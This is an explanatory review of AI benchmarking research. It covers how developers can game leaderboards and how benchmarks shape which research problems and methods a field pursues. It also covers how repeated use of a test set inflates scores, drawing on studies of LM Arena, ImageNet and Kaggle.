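Few items related to the kinds of work that workers wanted improved, especially in the mathematics tests. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, was the cheapest way to improve about half the items. Pretraining, the long initial stage of training on large amounts of text, was cheapest for only 14%. The researchers infer that equal weights steer developers towards whatever fine-tuning can fix.

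The conclusion about mathematics is tentative. It relies on workers' preferences, which, as Haupt and colleagues acknowledge, leave out students, scientists, consumers and safety. A different measure of value could reverse it. The figures for costs and noise also come from models far smaller than the leading ones. A more serious problem is that the researchers' model attaches social value to performance on the items themselves. If a developer can raise that performance by training on a particular kind of question, the formula may treat an item as easy to improve when the underlying ability has barely changed.

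### Whether the ranking still follows quality

*Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) models developers who train their systems for a benchmark to raise their scores. Each system has a fixed underlying quality. The extra training costs money and brings diminishing returns, and a better system always scores higher than a worse one given the same amount of it. Each developer's reward depends only on its rank.

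If the competition reaches an equilibrium, stronger systems rank above weaker ones. A stronger system needs less extra training to reach any given score, and the higher the score, the less it needs relative to a weaker system. So if a weaker system ranked above a stronger one, and the extra training needed to get there was worthwhile for its developer, it would also be worthwhile for the stronger system's developer to retake the place, and the ranking would not be an equilibrium.

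The competition may never settle, though. The last-placed developer gains nothing from training that doesn't lift it past the next system, so in an equilibrium it does none. The developer above it then has no challenger to fend off and does none either, and the same reasoning continues to the top. The only possible equilibrium is therefore one in which nobody trains for the benchmark at all. It breaks down if any developer can overtake its neighbour for less than the higher place is worth:

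cost of overtaking < Rᵣ₋₁ − Rᵣ

where Rᵣ is the reward for rank r. If first place is worth 100, second place is worth 60 and overtaking costs 10, the second developer will do it. The former leader then has a reason to train as well, and so on without a resting point. The ranking at any moment may depend on who trained for the test most recently.

Chen and colleagues expect small gains to change the rankings wherever scores bunch together, as they do on very easy and very hard benchmarks. The crowding at the top of LM Arena suggests that small gains may now change the rankings there too.

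One proposed remedy, tune-before-test, is for the evaluator to give every system the same extra training on the benchmark's kind of task before scoring it. Further training then improves each system much less, so a developer needs far more of it to overtake a competitor. One experiment applied this to five sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of language models, on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Without the shared training, 18 additional training steps would have been enough to change the ranking, but after 3,000 shared steps it would have taken 384,668.

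The second number is an extrapolation. The researchers trained the models for up to 3,000 steps, fitted curves to the results, and extended the curves to more than a hundred times as many steps. They also used model size as a stand-in for quality within one model family, so the experiment doesn't test whether the method would rank rival companies' systems correctly. The experiment is good evidence that a little preparation matters much less once every model has had a lot of it. The evaluator needs computing power for the extra training and access to train each system, which developers of closed models may not want to provide. The procedure may also favor systems that adapt quickly over ones that were more able to begin with.

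This negative result about equilibrium depends on rewarding developers for rank. Raman and colleagues instead assume that developers care about their win rate, which rises smoothly, so a small improvement brings a small benefit and the contest can reach an equilibrium. A developer that wants to advertise the top-ranked model is closer to the rank-based version, since passing a rival by a small margin is worth as much as passing it by a large one. Chen and colleagues also consider only cases where each developer chooses a fixed level of effort, so an equilibrium in which developers randomise may still exist.

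### Entering the same model more than once

A developer can also climb a head-to-head leaderboard without improving its models. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) study developers that enter several identical or nearly identical models, such as versions saved at different points in the same training run.

Entering extra copies of a model can raise a developer's chance of ranking first because ratings come from a limited number of votes. If three developers have equally good models, only luck separates them, and each has a one-in-three chance of coming first. If one developer enters a second copy, it has two of the four entries, and its chance rises to one half. Hays and colleagues call this the lottery-ticket effect.

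The other models also have to compete against the extra entry, and this new-competitor effect can help or hurt the developer that entered the copy. Hays and colleagues prove that the effect is small when there are many votes for each pair of models, because the change in any model's chance of winning shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of votes. Copying therefore helps when a model has a reasonable but uncertain chance of coming first, and is pointless when the model has no real chance or is sure to win.

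Close contests are common on Arena. When Hays and colleagues wrote, the top model beat the 20th-ranked one in only 58% of votes. A developer may also want to rank first among open models or cheap ones, so there are more contests in which a copy might help. In simulations based on Arena data, some models rose substantially after their developer entered one or a few copies. The copies are all public, unlike the private variants a developer might test before releasing only the best. The developer benefits because its reward depends only on its highest-placed model.

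The proof assumes that all voters share the same underlying preferences and differ only by chance. Real voters may want different things, and a model may do unusually well against one rival. Other people's entries could then have more effect on a model's rank. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) added ten copies of whichever model was most favourable to a chosen target and recalculated the ranking. One target rose from 19th place to fourth, though gains of one to seven places were more typical.

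Hays and colleagues propose a rule called You-Rank-We-Rank to reduce the advantage of entering copies. Each developer must submit a ranking of its own models. If the votes contradict that ranking, the leaderboard gives all the models involved the lowest of their scores. Suppose a developer ranks copy A above copy B, and B happens to score higher. Both then receive A's score, so the developer doesn't benefit from B's luck. The developer can still gain slightly by entering copies, but the gain shrinks as votes accumulate. The rule also makes the overall ranking more accurate if developers rank their own models correctly, and in simulations accuracy improved even when they made some mistakes.

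## How benchmarks direct a field's problems and methods

Benchmarks affect academic researchers' chances of getting publications, grants and jobs, even though these researchers aren't usually selling a model. Reviewers expect results on particular tests, so authors reuse the data that reviewers recognise. More researchers then adopt the methods that suit those data, and funders like work whose progress they can measure. Several groups have measured parts of this process, but it is much harder to establish whether it has led the field towards worse problems or methods.

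### What reviewers ask for

Researchers can test a new method on any data, but they need reviewers to accept the paper. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) describe the complaints that machine-learning researchers come to expect from reviewers: the paper leaves out a particular data set, or its method doesn't match the best published result on one. Dehghani and colleagues also checked the papers with more than 500 citations that proposed improvements to pretrained language models, and found that all of them reported results on GLUE, a collection of English sentence-understanding tasks.

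The pressure to compare against the best current models varies between fields. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer scientists about leaderboards for large language models. All three who worked on natural language processing said reviewers expected these comparisons. The two who studied human–computer interaction and the two who worked on systems and privacy reported no such pressure. Papers on human–computer interaction could use older models, and systems and privacy researchers judged each other's work by formal proofs and other theoretical guarantees.

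These expectations can favour rich laboratories. One participant said reviewers sometimes asked why the work didn't use a larger model, which an academic budget couldn't pay for. Another avoided crowded benchmarks and looked for areas where the top models did badly. Researchers can therefore also use leaderboards to find neglected problems.

Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed eight people, recruited through one Canadian university and personal referrals. So few people can't show how common their views are, but the interviews suggest that researchers may work towards a benchmark without trusting it. Seven of the eight thought companies could game fixed tests, and seven relied mainly on colleagues' recommendations when choosing a model. Sadeghi and colleagues also conclude that all eight distrusted leaderboards but used them as rough guides. This conclusion is less convincing, because five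 had known little or nothing about these leaderboards, and the interviewer showed participants examples during the interviews.

### A few data sets from a few institutions

If authors choose data that reviewers will recognise, research should concentrate on a few data sets. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Koch, Denton and colleagues tested this with records from Papers With Code, a website that catalogued machine-learning papers and the data they used. They counted 49,008 uses of data sets across 133 research communities, each working on one task, such as face recognition or sentiment analysis.

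They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. If papers use data set i a total of xᵢ times, and the n data sets have an average of x̄ uses each, then

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

The researchers multiplied this by n/(n − 1) to correct for small samples. A score of 0 means a community uses all its data sets equally, and 1 means every paper uses the same one. A community that uses one data set seven times and three others once each scores 0.6, the median across communities in 2020. After adjusting for each community's size and age, they estimated that the score had risen by 0.113 since 2015.

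In the median community, data sets borrowed from other communities accounted for about 58% of use, and in computer vision they accounted for 72%. Only 7.5% of papers on image generation tested their systems on data built for that task. Yet most communities had created more data sets than they had borrowed, so researchers were building suitable data that others weren't using. Bernard Koch suggested a social reason in AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), an interview about the study. An author may know of a more appropriate data set but still need a widely recognised one for the paper to seem legitimate.

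Data sets introduced by just twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses. This is partly because a very good data set can cost millions of dollars, and few organisations own data such as driving logs from self-driving cars. The institutions that can pay also decide what the data contain. Companies, the US military or the Chinese government were the sole funders of four of the eight leading face recognition data sets.

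NLP was an exception. Its researchers borrowed only 27% of the time in the median community, and concentration rose more slowly there. This is a little surprising, because only the NLP researchers complained about reviewers in the interviews. Perhaps reviewers in NLP insist on comparisons with the newest models and are less attached to particular data. The five years between the two studies may also explain the difference.

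*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) used a later copy of the same website to follow 3,765 vision and language benchmarks over time. Only about half had results from three or more dates. Among language data sets whose first results appeared in 2018, the most popular 22% featured in as many papers as all the others combined. Publishing a new benchmark therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone will work on its problem.

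Ott and colleagues also sorted 1,079 histories of record scores by shape. The record kept rising in 460, rose early and then levelled off in 378, and stayed flat before jumping in 241. A levelled-off record can mean that systems have reached the test's ceiling, that nobody knows how to improve them, or that researchers have lost interest, and the curve alone doesn't show which. When systems reach a test's ceiling, researchers tend to move to a new test. New language benchmarks appeared rapidly from 2015 to 2018. Fewer appeared in 2020, and those focused on inference and reasoning, probably because models had become more capable in these areas.

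Both studies found concentration, but they used the same source, which volunteers helped compile, and their data end before chatbots became popular. Some concentration is necessary, as Koch and colleagues accept. If every group used its own data, their scores would be as hard to compare as those of the early handwriting researchers. Koch told AIhub that their study measured the risk of distorted progress and ethical harm, but that they could not say whether either was happening.

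### How the choice of tasks changes the winner

A benchmark with several tasks usually reports an average score, so the people who choose the tasks influence which method ranks first. Dehghani and colleagues took the scores of more than 55 language models on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE with eight tasks, and recalculated the ranking for each of the 70 possible sets of four tasks. Six different models ranked first across these sets, and almost 60 of the 70 rankings disagreed with one another on the top three or five places.

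They found the same with Long Range Arena, which compares designs for handling long inputs. The model with the best overall score didn't come first on any of the five tasks they examined. A second model won if they dropped a task about nested lists, and a third won if they instead dropped a task about tracing paths.

One computer-vision study compared 32 models on 19 tasks that ranged from labelling photographs to detecting cancer and judging depth. On average, the ranking of models on a single task had a correlation of about 0.6 with their overall ranking, where 1 would mean an identical order. For some tasks the correlation was negative, so models that did well overall tended to do badly on them.

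This seems to conflict with Moritz Hardt's report that rankings of image classifiers carry over well between data sets. A likely explanation is that using new pictures for the same task is a much smaller change than switching from pet photographs to depth estimation. Some of the reversals on SuperGLUE may also be due to chance, because many of the models were variants of one design. Even so, a researcher who reads "best model" as "best at language" or "best at vision" is relying heavily on which tasks someone chose for the benchmark.

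A benchmark's list of tasks can favour a whole family of methods. Seven of GLUE's tasks require a model to relate two or more pieces of text. This suits the Transformer, the neural-network design behind most large language models, because it can compare the words of one text directly with those of another. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that other, equally reasonable tasks might have encouraged researchers to develop language models based on convolutional networks, which are better known for image recognition.

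A small early lead can then grow, because other groups tune the leading method, copy its settings and start from its trained weights. A different approach that arrives later has to beat a method that thousands of people have already improved. Dehghani and colleagues call the whole process a lottery because a method's success depends on the choice of tasks and on timing, as well as on how good the method is.

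### What sponsors pay for

Funders can choose the task before any researcher does. In *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), an interview study of NLP researchers, senior academics recall DARPA's "patient money", which came without required results. Researchers showed off small demonstrations, and one recalled that a demonstration succeeded if people were amazed that a machine could do such a thing at all. This informal standard worked while everyone at a conference knew everyone else. Some participants thought that benchmarks took over because the field had grown too large to rely on personal networks.

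DARPA's move to common tasks changed which methods could get funding. Freiesleben and Zezulka think that DARPA's authority and resources helped to shift AI from symbolic methods, which rely on explicit rules and logic, to machine learning. The format probably helped too, because a common task came with training data that a learning system could use immediately and a set of hand-written rules could not.

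A sponsor can also use a test to attract researchers to a problem. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, cite the example of FERET, a face recognition challenge. NIST spent more than $6.5 million on it between 1993 and 1998 to encourage work on a technology the Department of Defense wanted.

### Chess and tree search

Chess was a favourite test of AI long before anyone called it a "benchmark". It was also part of the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union, so a strong program brought national prestige. Programmers in the 1960s found that the best way to win games was to search a tree of possible moves. The program works through each move, each reply and so on, and scores the final positions. It then picks the move that leaves it best off if the opponent always makes the most damaging reply, a rule known as minimax.

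Raji and colleagues cite the historian Nathan Ensmenger's argument that deep search and minimax came to dominate AI research in that decade, at the expense of other problems and approaches. People had been interested in chess as a way to study intelligence, but tournaments rewarded programs only for winning, and programs that looked further ahead won more games. Tournaments therefore offered little to researchers who wanted to know how people play well without examining so many positions.

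### ImageNet and deep learning

ImageNet first helped a neglected method, neural networks, and later helped to crowd out others. In the late 1990s, support vector machines, which classify examples by finding the widest margin between two groups, looked stronger than neural networks on the benchmarks of the day, and many researchers switched to them. Then in 2012, a neural network trained on graphics chips won the ImageNet contest.

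In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), a collection of researchers' opinions, Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that deep learning once carried considerable stigma. He thinks that without benchmarks such as ImageNet, the field might have taken many more years to accept deep learning, or might still not have done so. This is one person's judgement, but it is plausible, because sceptics already understood and respected the test and couldn't easily dismiss the result as a demonstration designed to favour the method.

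ImageNet gave neural networks training data they had lacked, as well as a public contest against other methods. Deep networks need many examples, and when ImageNet appeared, it had about 100 times as many images as the most popular vision benchmarks. It is hard to say how much of the networks' success came from the contest and how much would have followed from releasing the images without one.

*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) connects benchmarking both to the rise of deep learning and to a narrowing of the field's standards. *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) draws on Koch and Peterson's history of the earlier period. AI researchers then had no agreed way to settle disputes about intelligence, and benchmarks let them set those disputes aside and measure what systems could do.

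Several established approaches, including support vector machines and Bayesian networks, faded quickly after deep learning took off around 2014. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of research on AI evaluation, summarises Koch and Peterson's argument that narrow benchmarks were partly to blame. Researchers could reliably raise a deep network's accuracy by making it bigger, but the other approaches had no equally reliable way to set records. If prestigious publications require record accuracy, Koch and Peterson write, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods, not innovating new ones". Koch also lists privacy violations, harm to underpaid data workers and high energy use among the consequences of rewarding scale.

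An abandoned method is stronger evidence that benchmarks influence which methods researchers pursue if it had advantages that accuracy doesn't measure, such as needing little compute or being easy to explain. Researchers might have kept developing it if reviewers had given credit for those advantages. The disappearance of older methods alone doesn't prove this influence, because researchers should abandon methods that work less well.

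### Whether a benchmark can be general

Raji and colleagues object to the claim that tests like GLUE and ImageNet measure general "language understanding" or "visual understanding." The title of their paper refers to a children's book in which Grover, from *Sesame Street*, visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. They think a general benchmark is as impossible as that museum, because any data set is a finite collection that particular people made for particular reasons.

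A high score on GLUE or ImageNet shows that a system can do that benchmark's tasks with its data, but Raji and colleagues argue that it can't establish a general ability, and that adding more data wouldn't solve the problem. They base this on how the benchmarks' creators chose the contents. A general test of a mental ability should start from a theory of what that ability involves. GLUE's creators instead asked colleagues for suggestions, received about 30, and filtered them largely on practical grounds such as licensing and whether models still had room to improve. ImageNet's creators borrowed its categories from WordNet, which other researchers had built for a different purpose, and 45% of the images in its 2011 version came from the United States, compared with about 1% each from China and India.

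They also quote Kiri Wagstaff, who complained in 2012 that many researchers had competed to classify irises and mushrooms with no apparent effect on botany or mycology. She pointed out that an accuracy of 80% may be good enough for classifying irises but is too low for deciding whether a mushroom is safe to eat.

This is a convincing objection to claims like Microsoft's in 2021 that beating the human score on SuperGLUE was an important milestone towards general AI. It is a weaker objection to the benchmarks themselves, and Raji and colleagues say they don't deny that benchmarks are useful. Researchers needed a shared test of whether one pretrained model could handle several language tasks, and GLUE provided one. Methods can also be more general than the tests that made them popular. Lotfi and colleagues trace the attention mechanism, the central part of the Transformer, to work on machine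 translation. Researchers later adapted it to predict protein structures, though they could not have known from translation scores that this would work.

Raji and colleagues would prefer benchmarks for specific practical tasks, along with methods such as error analysis and tests of a system's components. This approach might have helped the field understand its systems better, but it might also have delayed the discovery that one method worked nearly everywhere. Neither possibility can be checked, because there is no second field to compare with this one.

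### Records or ideas

Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, argues that a record benchmark score may teach researchers very little, even when the improvement is real. A team that changes the model's design, the data and the training method at once may not know which change raised the score. Diaz-Rodriguez proposes that researchers start with an idea about how a system works, derive a pattern that should appear if the idea is right, and design an experiment to look for it.

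In a hypothetical example, a researcher suspects that longer prompts keep a language model closer to the prompt's topic. If so, the similarity between prompt and output should rise with the prompt's length. The researcher could test this with 200 documents, a few freely available models and, as a control, an older kind of network that lacks the relevant mechanism and shouldn't show the pattern. Diaz-Rodriguez expects reviewers today would ask for the newest models and a leaderboard result. These would cost a lot and reveal nothing more about the mechanism, so a small laboratory might never publish the idea.

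Researchers who choose both the prediction and the experiment can end up confirming a favourite theory, even without meaning to. Diaz-Rodriguez replies that precise predictions and good controls can make a small experiment as rigorous as a benchmark. That may be true, but somebody has to judge whether the controls are good. Koch told AIhub that for some tasks perhaps only five graduate students can read a paper, inspect its code and assess it in detail, whereas a much wider audience can see from a benchmark what the paper has achieved. He thinks machine learning grew so quickly partly because its researchers could rely less on peer review and theoretical agreement, both of which are slow.

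Judging papers by their ideas would bring back some of that work. The paper's own examples of benchmark-driven research also include GPT-3 and AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest. Researchers who started from ideas about mechanisms might have built equally important systems with less computing power, but the field never gave that approach as much money or attention.

### Ideas that mature late

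Lotfi and colleagues worry about ideas whose value nobody can recognise yet. They borrow the biological term "exaptation", for a trait that evolved for one purpose and later became important for another. For example, jaw bones in the ancestors of early mammals became part of the middle ear. An idea can also become important for a new purpose, but only if someone preserves it until then. If reviewers and funders select work by its current scores, they may eliminate an idea before the problem or equipment that would make it valuable exists.

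They give several examples:

- Researchers tried neural networks for translation in 1997, but statistical methods dominated until about 2014, when there was enough data and computing power for neural systems to win.
- The LSTM, a neural network with a form of memory, also dates from 1997. It attracted few citations for years and later powered voice assistants.
- The mathematics behind backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, appeared in a 1970 master's thesis about rounding errors, which didn't mention neural networks.

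All these ideas survived, so they are weak evidence that benchmarks kill ideas. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that benchmark results eventually vindicated neural translation. Another of their examples is the 2014 paper on generative adversarial networks, which train one network to produce convincing fakes and another to spot them. The paper didn't claim to produce better images than existing methods, and one reviewer doubted that it was strong enough, but the conference accepted it. Neural networks also had lean years before common tasks became the norm, so fashion and a shortage of money can threaten an idea even without a leaderboard.

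Lotfi and colleagues answer that nobody can list the ideas that disappeared, just as conservationists can't say which extinct species would have proved useful, yet people still think it wise to protect biodiversity. They also cite an analysis of 110,000 AI papers, which found that the variety of topics had stopped growing and that companies' research was less varied than universities'. They don't claim benchmarks are the only cause, since computing costs and the success of deep learning would also push researchers toward similar work. They worry most about questions such as whether a system is safe, because researchers haven't agreed on what success would look like and may settle on a poor measure too early.

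Lotfi and colleagues argue that the coordination benchmarks provide has drawbacks, but it also produced much of the progress they want to build on, and they don't propose to give it up. They suggest that conferences rank papers separately for novelty and benchmark performance, and accept the best from each list. They also suggest supporting exploratory projects for a limited time and checking later how they turned out. Records of these outcomes couldn't recover the ideas that the field has already lost, but after ten years or so they might show whether reviewers can pick out promising work without benchmark scores.

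## How repeated use of a test set inflates scores

Reviewers and sponsors pay most attention to the record score on a benchmark. A record is the highest of many results and usually reflects some luck, so it tends to overstate how good the system is. This happens even if nobody cheats and no model has trained on the test items (a separate problem called contamination). The overstatement can grow much larger when developers use each score to decide what to submit next.

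### The best of many scores

Suppose 100 systems answer 1,000 independent yes/no questions, and each system is really just guessing, with a true accuracy of 50%. The standard error of each score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 1.6 percentage points

so most of the scores fall between about 48% and 52%. The highest of 100 independent draws from a bell curve lies, on average, about 2.5 standard errors above the centre. The top system should therefore score about 54%, which is 4 points more than it deserves. On 1,000 fresh questions it would probably fall back to around 50%.

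When scores depend partly on luck, the winning system's score tends to overstate its ability. The excess grows slowly with the number of systems, from about 2.4 points for the best of 10 to 5.1 for the best of 1,000. Using a larger test set reduces it more effectively than comparing fewer systems. With 10,000 questions, the best of 100 systems would score only about 1.3 points too high.

The excess is also smaller when the systems differ widely in accuracy. A system that is 10 points better than all the others would win without any luck, so its winning score would be close to its true accuracy. Picking the top scorer inflates its score most when many systems are nearly equal, as they now are at the top of LM Arena.

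### Submissions fixed in advance and submissions that adapt

The 100 guessers existed before anyone saw a score. For submissions fixed in advance like this, Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard guarantee. If k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test items, the probability that any of the k scores is wrong by more than ε is at most

2k × exp(−2ε²n)

Setting this to 5% and solving for ε gives √(log(40k) / 2n), where log is the natural logarithm. With 1,000 items and 100 submissions, there is at least a 95% chance that every score is within 6.4 points of its true value. With 10,000 submissions, the margin widens only to 8.0 points. Apart from constants, the margin grows as √(log(k)/n), so a test set remains reliable for a great many submissions of this kind.

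When developers hill-climb, each score affects what they submit next, so the guarantee no longer applies. The resulting inflation is called adaptive overfitting.

Blum and Hardt describe an attack that shows how much repeated submissions can inflate a score. A contestant submits many lists of random yes/no answers, keeps those that score at least 50%, and then submits a final list made by taking the majority vote of the kept lists on each item. The kept lists were each slightly lucky on the test items, and the vote combines their luck. On 1,000 items, 100 random lists would produce a final score of about 57%, and 400 lists would produce about 64%, while the best single list out of 400 would score less than 55%. The final list still does no better than chance on new items, because it is built from random answers.

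The inflation in this attack grows at least in proportion to √(k/n), so quadrupling the submissions roughly doubles it until the score gets close to the maximum. When the leaderboard reports exact scores, no strategy can inflate them much more than this, because the known upper limit has the same form apart from logarithmic factors. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) note in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that the attack resembles the common practice of combining the models that did best on the test.

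A large test set can reliably score far more models when nobody has used it to choose them. Mania and colleagues calculate that if 257,397 models, each about 76% accurate, were chosen without using ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, there would be a 95% chance that every model's score on those images was within one percentage point of its true accuracy. On a yes/no test of the same size, combining about 100 random submissions by a vote based on their scores would be enough to inflate a score by one percentage point.

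### The Ladder

The attacker learns something from every score, even the scores of useless submissions. Kaggle limits this by restricting how often teams can submit and, to some extent, how many decimal places it reports. Blum and Hardt's alternative, the Ladder, restricts which scores the contestant sees.

The organiser chooses a step size η. When a submission arrives, the Ladder compares its error on the test set with the contestant's best error so far:

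- If the new error is lower by more than η, the leaderboard shows it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
- Otherwise the leaderboard shows the old best again.

If the step is one point and a contestant with a posted accuracy of 54% submits a system that scores 54.6%, the leaderboard still shows 54%. The contestant learns only that the new system wasn't a full point better. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the posted score can improve at most about 100 times, however many systems the contestant submits. This gives the contestant very little information for reconstructing the answers.

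Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable step size, the best posted score is very likely to be within an amount of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the true best, where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test items. Because k appears only inside the logarithm, the expression grows slowly with more submissions. For 1,000 items, it rises only from 0.23 to 0.25 when k goes from 100 to 10,000. An error of 23 points is still large, though, and because of the cube root, halving it takes about eight times as much data.

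In Blum and Hardt's experiments, the Ladder did far better than this. They used a version that sets its own step by checking whether the improvement is larger than the noise in the difference between two submissions. They call this test heuristic because it doesn't account for adaptation or for how many times the organiser applies it. In a simulated attack on 4,000 test labels, Kaggle's method reported strongly inflated scores, whereas the Ladder's error stayed within what chance would produce. Blum and Hardt then replayed 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle contest on photo quality. The Ladder's ranking was almost identical to Kaggle's, with a few swaps in the top ten, so the protection had very little effect on honest contestants.

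A contestant with several accounts can weaken the Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so ten accounts require ten times as much data as one account. The Ladder also gives no estimate for a submission that fails to beat the best so far. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes a more general safeguard, which answers questions about the test set only through a differentially private algorithm. Such an algorithm limits how much any one test item can affect the answer, for instance by adding noise.

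### New test sets for old benchmarks

Researchers have worried about repeated testing since at least 1973, when a textbook quoted in *Datasets* described it as a form of "training on the testing data". Popular test sets are often used for tens of thousands of evaluations, so by 2019 it was reasonable to suspect that a decade of progress on them was partly an illusion.

For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. The 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images came from the same larger collection as the originals. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 images uploaded to Flickr at around the same time as the originals and hired online workers to check the labels. They then ran published models on both the old and new test sets.

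| Model | Benchmark | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10 | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
| cuda-convnet | CIFAR-10 | 88.5% | 77.5% | 30 | 30 |
| PNASNet-large | ImageNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A-large | ImageNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
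| AlexNet | ImageNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Every model did worse on the new images, but the rankings hardly changed. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. When an ImageNet answer counted as right if the correct label was among the model's first five guesses, the best model's drop was equivalent to about five years of progress.

Recht and colleagues considered three possible causes. Chance could explain only about one point on a test of 10,000 images. Adaptive overfitting could explain more, but it should have hurt the newest models most, because their designers had the longest history of test results to learn from. The opposite happened. On CIFAR-10, the relationship was roughly

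new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

with both accuracies in percent. Two models that scored 90% and 95% on the old images would score about 79% and 88% on the new ones, so the better model's lead grows from 5 points to more than 8. The slope for ImageNet was 1.11. If developers had merely been learning the quirks of the old images, their later gains should have shrunk or vanished on the new ones.

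The remaining explanation was that the images themselves differed. Recht and colleagues tested this by building three versions of the new ImageNet set from the same pool of photographs, all correctly labelled. The versions differed in how often workers had agreed that an image belonged to its category. Compared with the old test set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the version closest to the original agreement rate, 3.2 points lower on a version with more agreement, and 2.1 points higher on the version with the most agreement. Small choices in how people select photographs can therefore change a score by about 14 points.

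The workers' agreement rate alone can't explain why models scored so much lower on the new images, because workers agreed on the images in the closest version slightly more often than on the originals (73% against 71%). Recht and colleagues also acknowledge that overfitting might have lowered every model's accuracy by about the same amount, which their comparison couldn't detect. To rule that out, researchers need new items from exactly the same source as the old ones. MNIST comes close to this, because its standard test set left out 50,000 digits that Chhavi Yadav and Léon Bottou later identified. Mania and colleagues report that Yadav and Bottou found no overfitting on their new MNIST test set.

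### Kaggle's hidden test sets

Kaggle contests offer a cleaner comparison. Like Netflix, Kaggle uses one part of the hidden data for the public leaderboard and another, private part to pick the winner. It normally splits the data at random, so public scores that are consistently higher than private scores suggest adaptive overfitting.

In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) compared public and private scores in 120 contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They looked most closely at the 34 contests that used plain accuracy. In most of these, the average difference between public and private accuracy was less than 2 points and was about as likely to be negative as positive. Five had larger gaps, but each had either a tiny test set (one public set contained just 90 items) or a split that wasn't properly random.

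Overfitting should be worst among the leaders, so Roelofs and colleagues also examined the top 10% of submissions. In the four largest contests, the clearest inflation was about one point. Using a finer statistical test, they found more differences between public and private scores than chance alone should produce. These differences were most marked among the top submissions and least marked among teams' first attempts, as one would expect from mild overfitting. The researchers suggest at least 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum to protect against overfitting.

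These results are good evidence that ordinary trial and error does much less harm than it could in the worst case. They may not apply fully to benchmarks without Kaggle's precautions. Kaggle limits how often teams submit, and it awards prizes based on hidden data, which leaves contestants little reason to exploit the public leaderboard. That deterrent is missing when a company wants to advertise a public score.

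Roelofs and colleagues chose not to analyse changes in rank, because near-equal submissions can change places by chance. In Blum and Hardt's photo contest, for example, of the nine submissions just below the leader, only those ranked eighth and ninth differed significantly from it on the private data after correction for multiple comparisons. Good models can still stay near the top of a ranking even if the order among the best few means very little.

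### Why rankings lasted better than scores

A harder test lowers everyone's score, but it usually leaves better systems ahead. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of this, which they present as an illustration and not as the true explanation. Each image has a difficulty, drawn from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and each classifier has a skill s. A classifier's accuracy is then

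Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If σ is 1 and the average difficulty is 0, classifiers with skills of 1 and 2 score 76% and 92%. If the average difficulty rises to 0.5, they score 64% and 86%. Both scores fall, the order stays the same and the better classifier loses less, as happened with the real models.

This helps explain why image classifiers' scores fell without much change in their ranking, but not why so much repeated testing caused so little overfitting. Mania and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the models are alike. They compared 66 ImageNet classifiers and found that a typical pair was either both right or both wrong on 85% of images. If their mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been 62%.

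Choosing the highest score from many models inflates it less when the models are similar. In the example of the 100 guessers, each system's luck was independent. If two systems give nearly the same answers, a lucky set of questions helps both, so entering the second adds little to the chance of an extreme score. Similarity also makes comparisons more precise, because the answers two models share cancel out when one score is subtracted from the other. With 10,000 images, the difference between the scores of two equally accurate models has a standard error of about 0.6 points if they disagree on 38% of the images, and about 0.4 points if they disagree on 15%.

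Mania and colleagues estimate that similarity between models lets researchers test about four times as many ImageNet models with the same guarantee. That estimate assumes the models are fixed in advance, so it doesn't show how much similarity helps when researchers use earlier test scores to choose new models. Mania and colleagues also prove that similarity can help in that case, but only if the models a researcher might try are similar enough.

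Researchers' habits may also protect them from overfitting to the test set. *Datasets*, which Moritz Hardt co-wrote, describes one such habit as the leaderboard principle, in which researchers publish a model only if it clearly beats the previous record. If they also ignore small differences when deciding what to try next, they are roughly following the Ladder without meaning to. This explanation and the limited variety of models could both be true, and Recht and colleagues thought their results offered little evidence for choosing between them.

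Hardt and his co-authors conclude from the replications that a statement such as "image classifiers are 95% accurate" has no fixed meaning, because accuracy depends so much on which images are tested. For instance, the best ImageNet model would pass a 75% threshold on the old images but fail it on the new ones.

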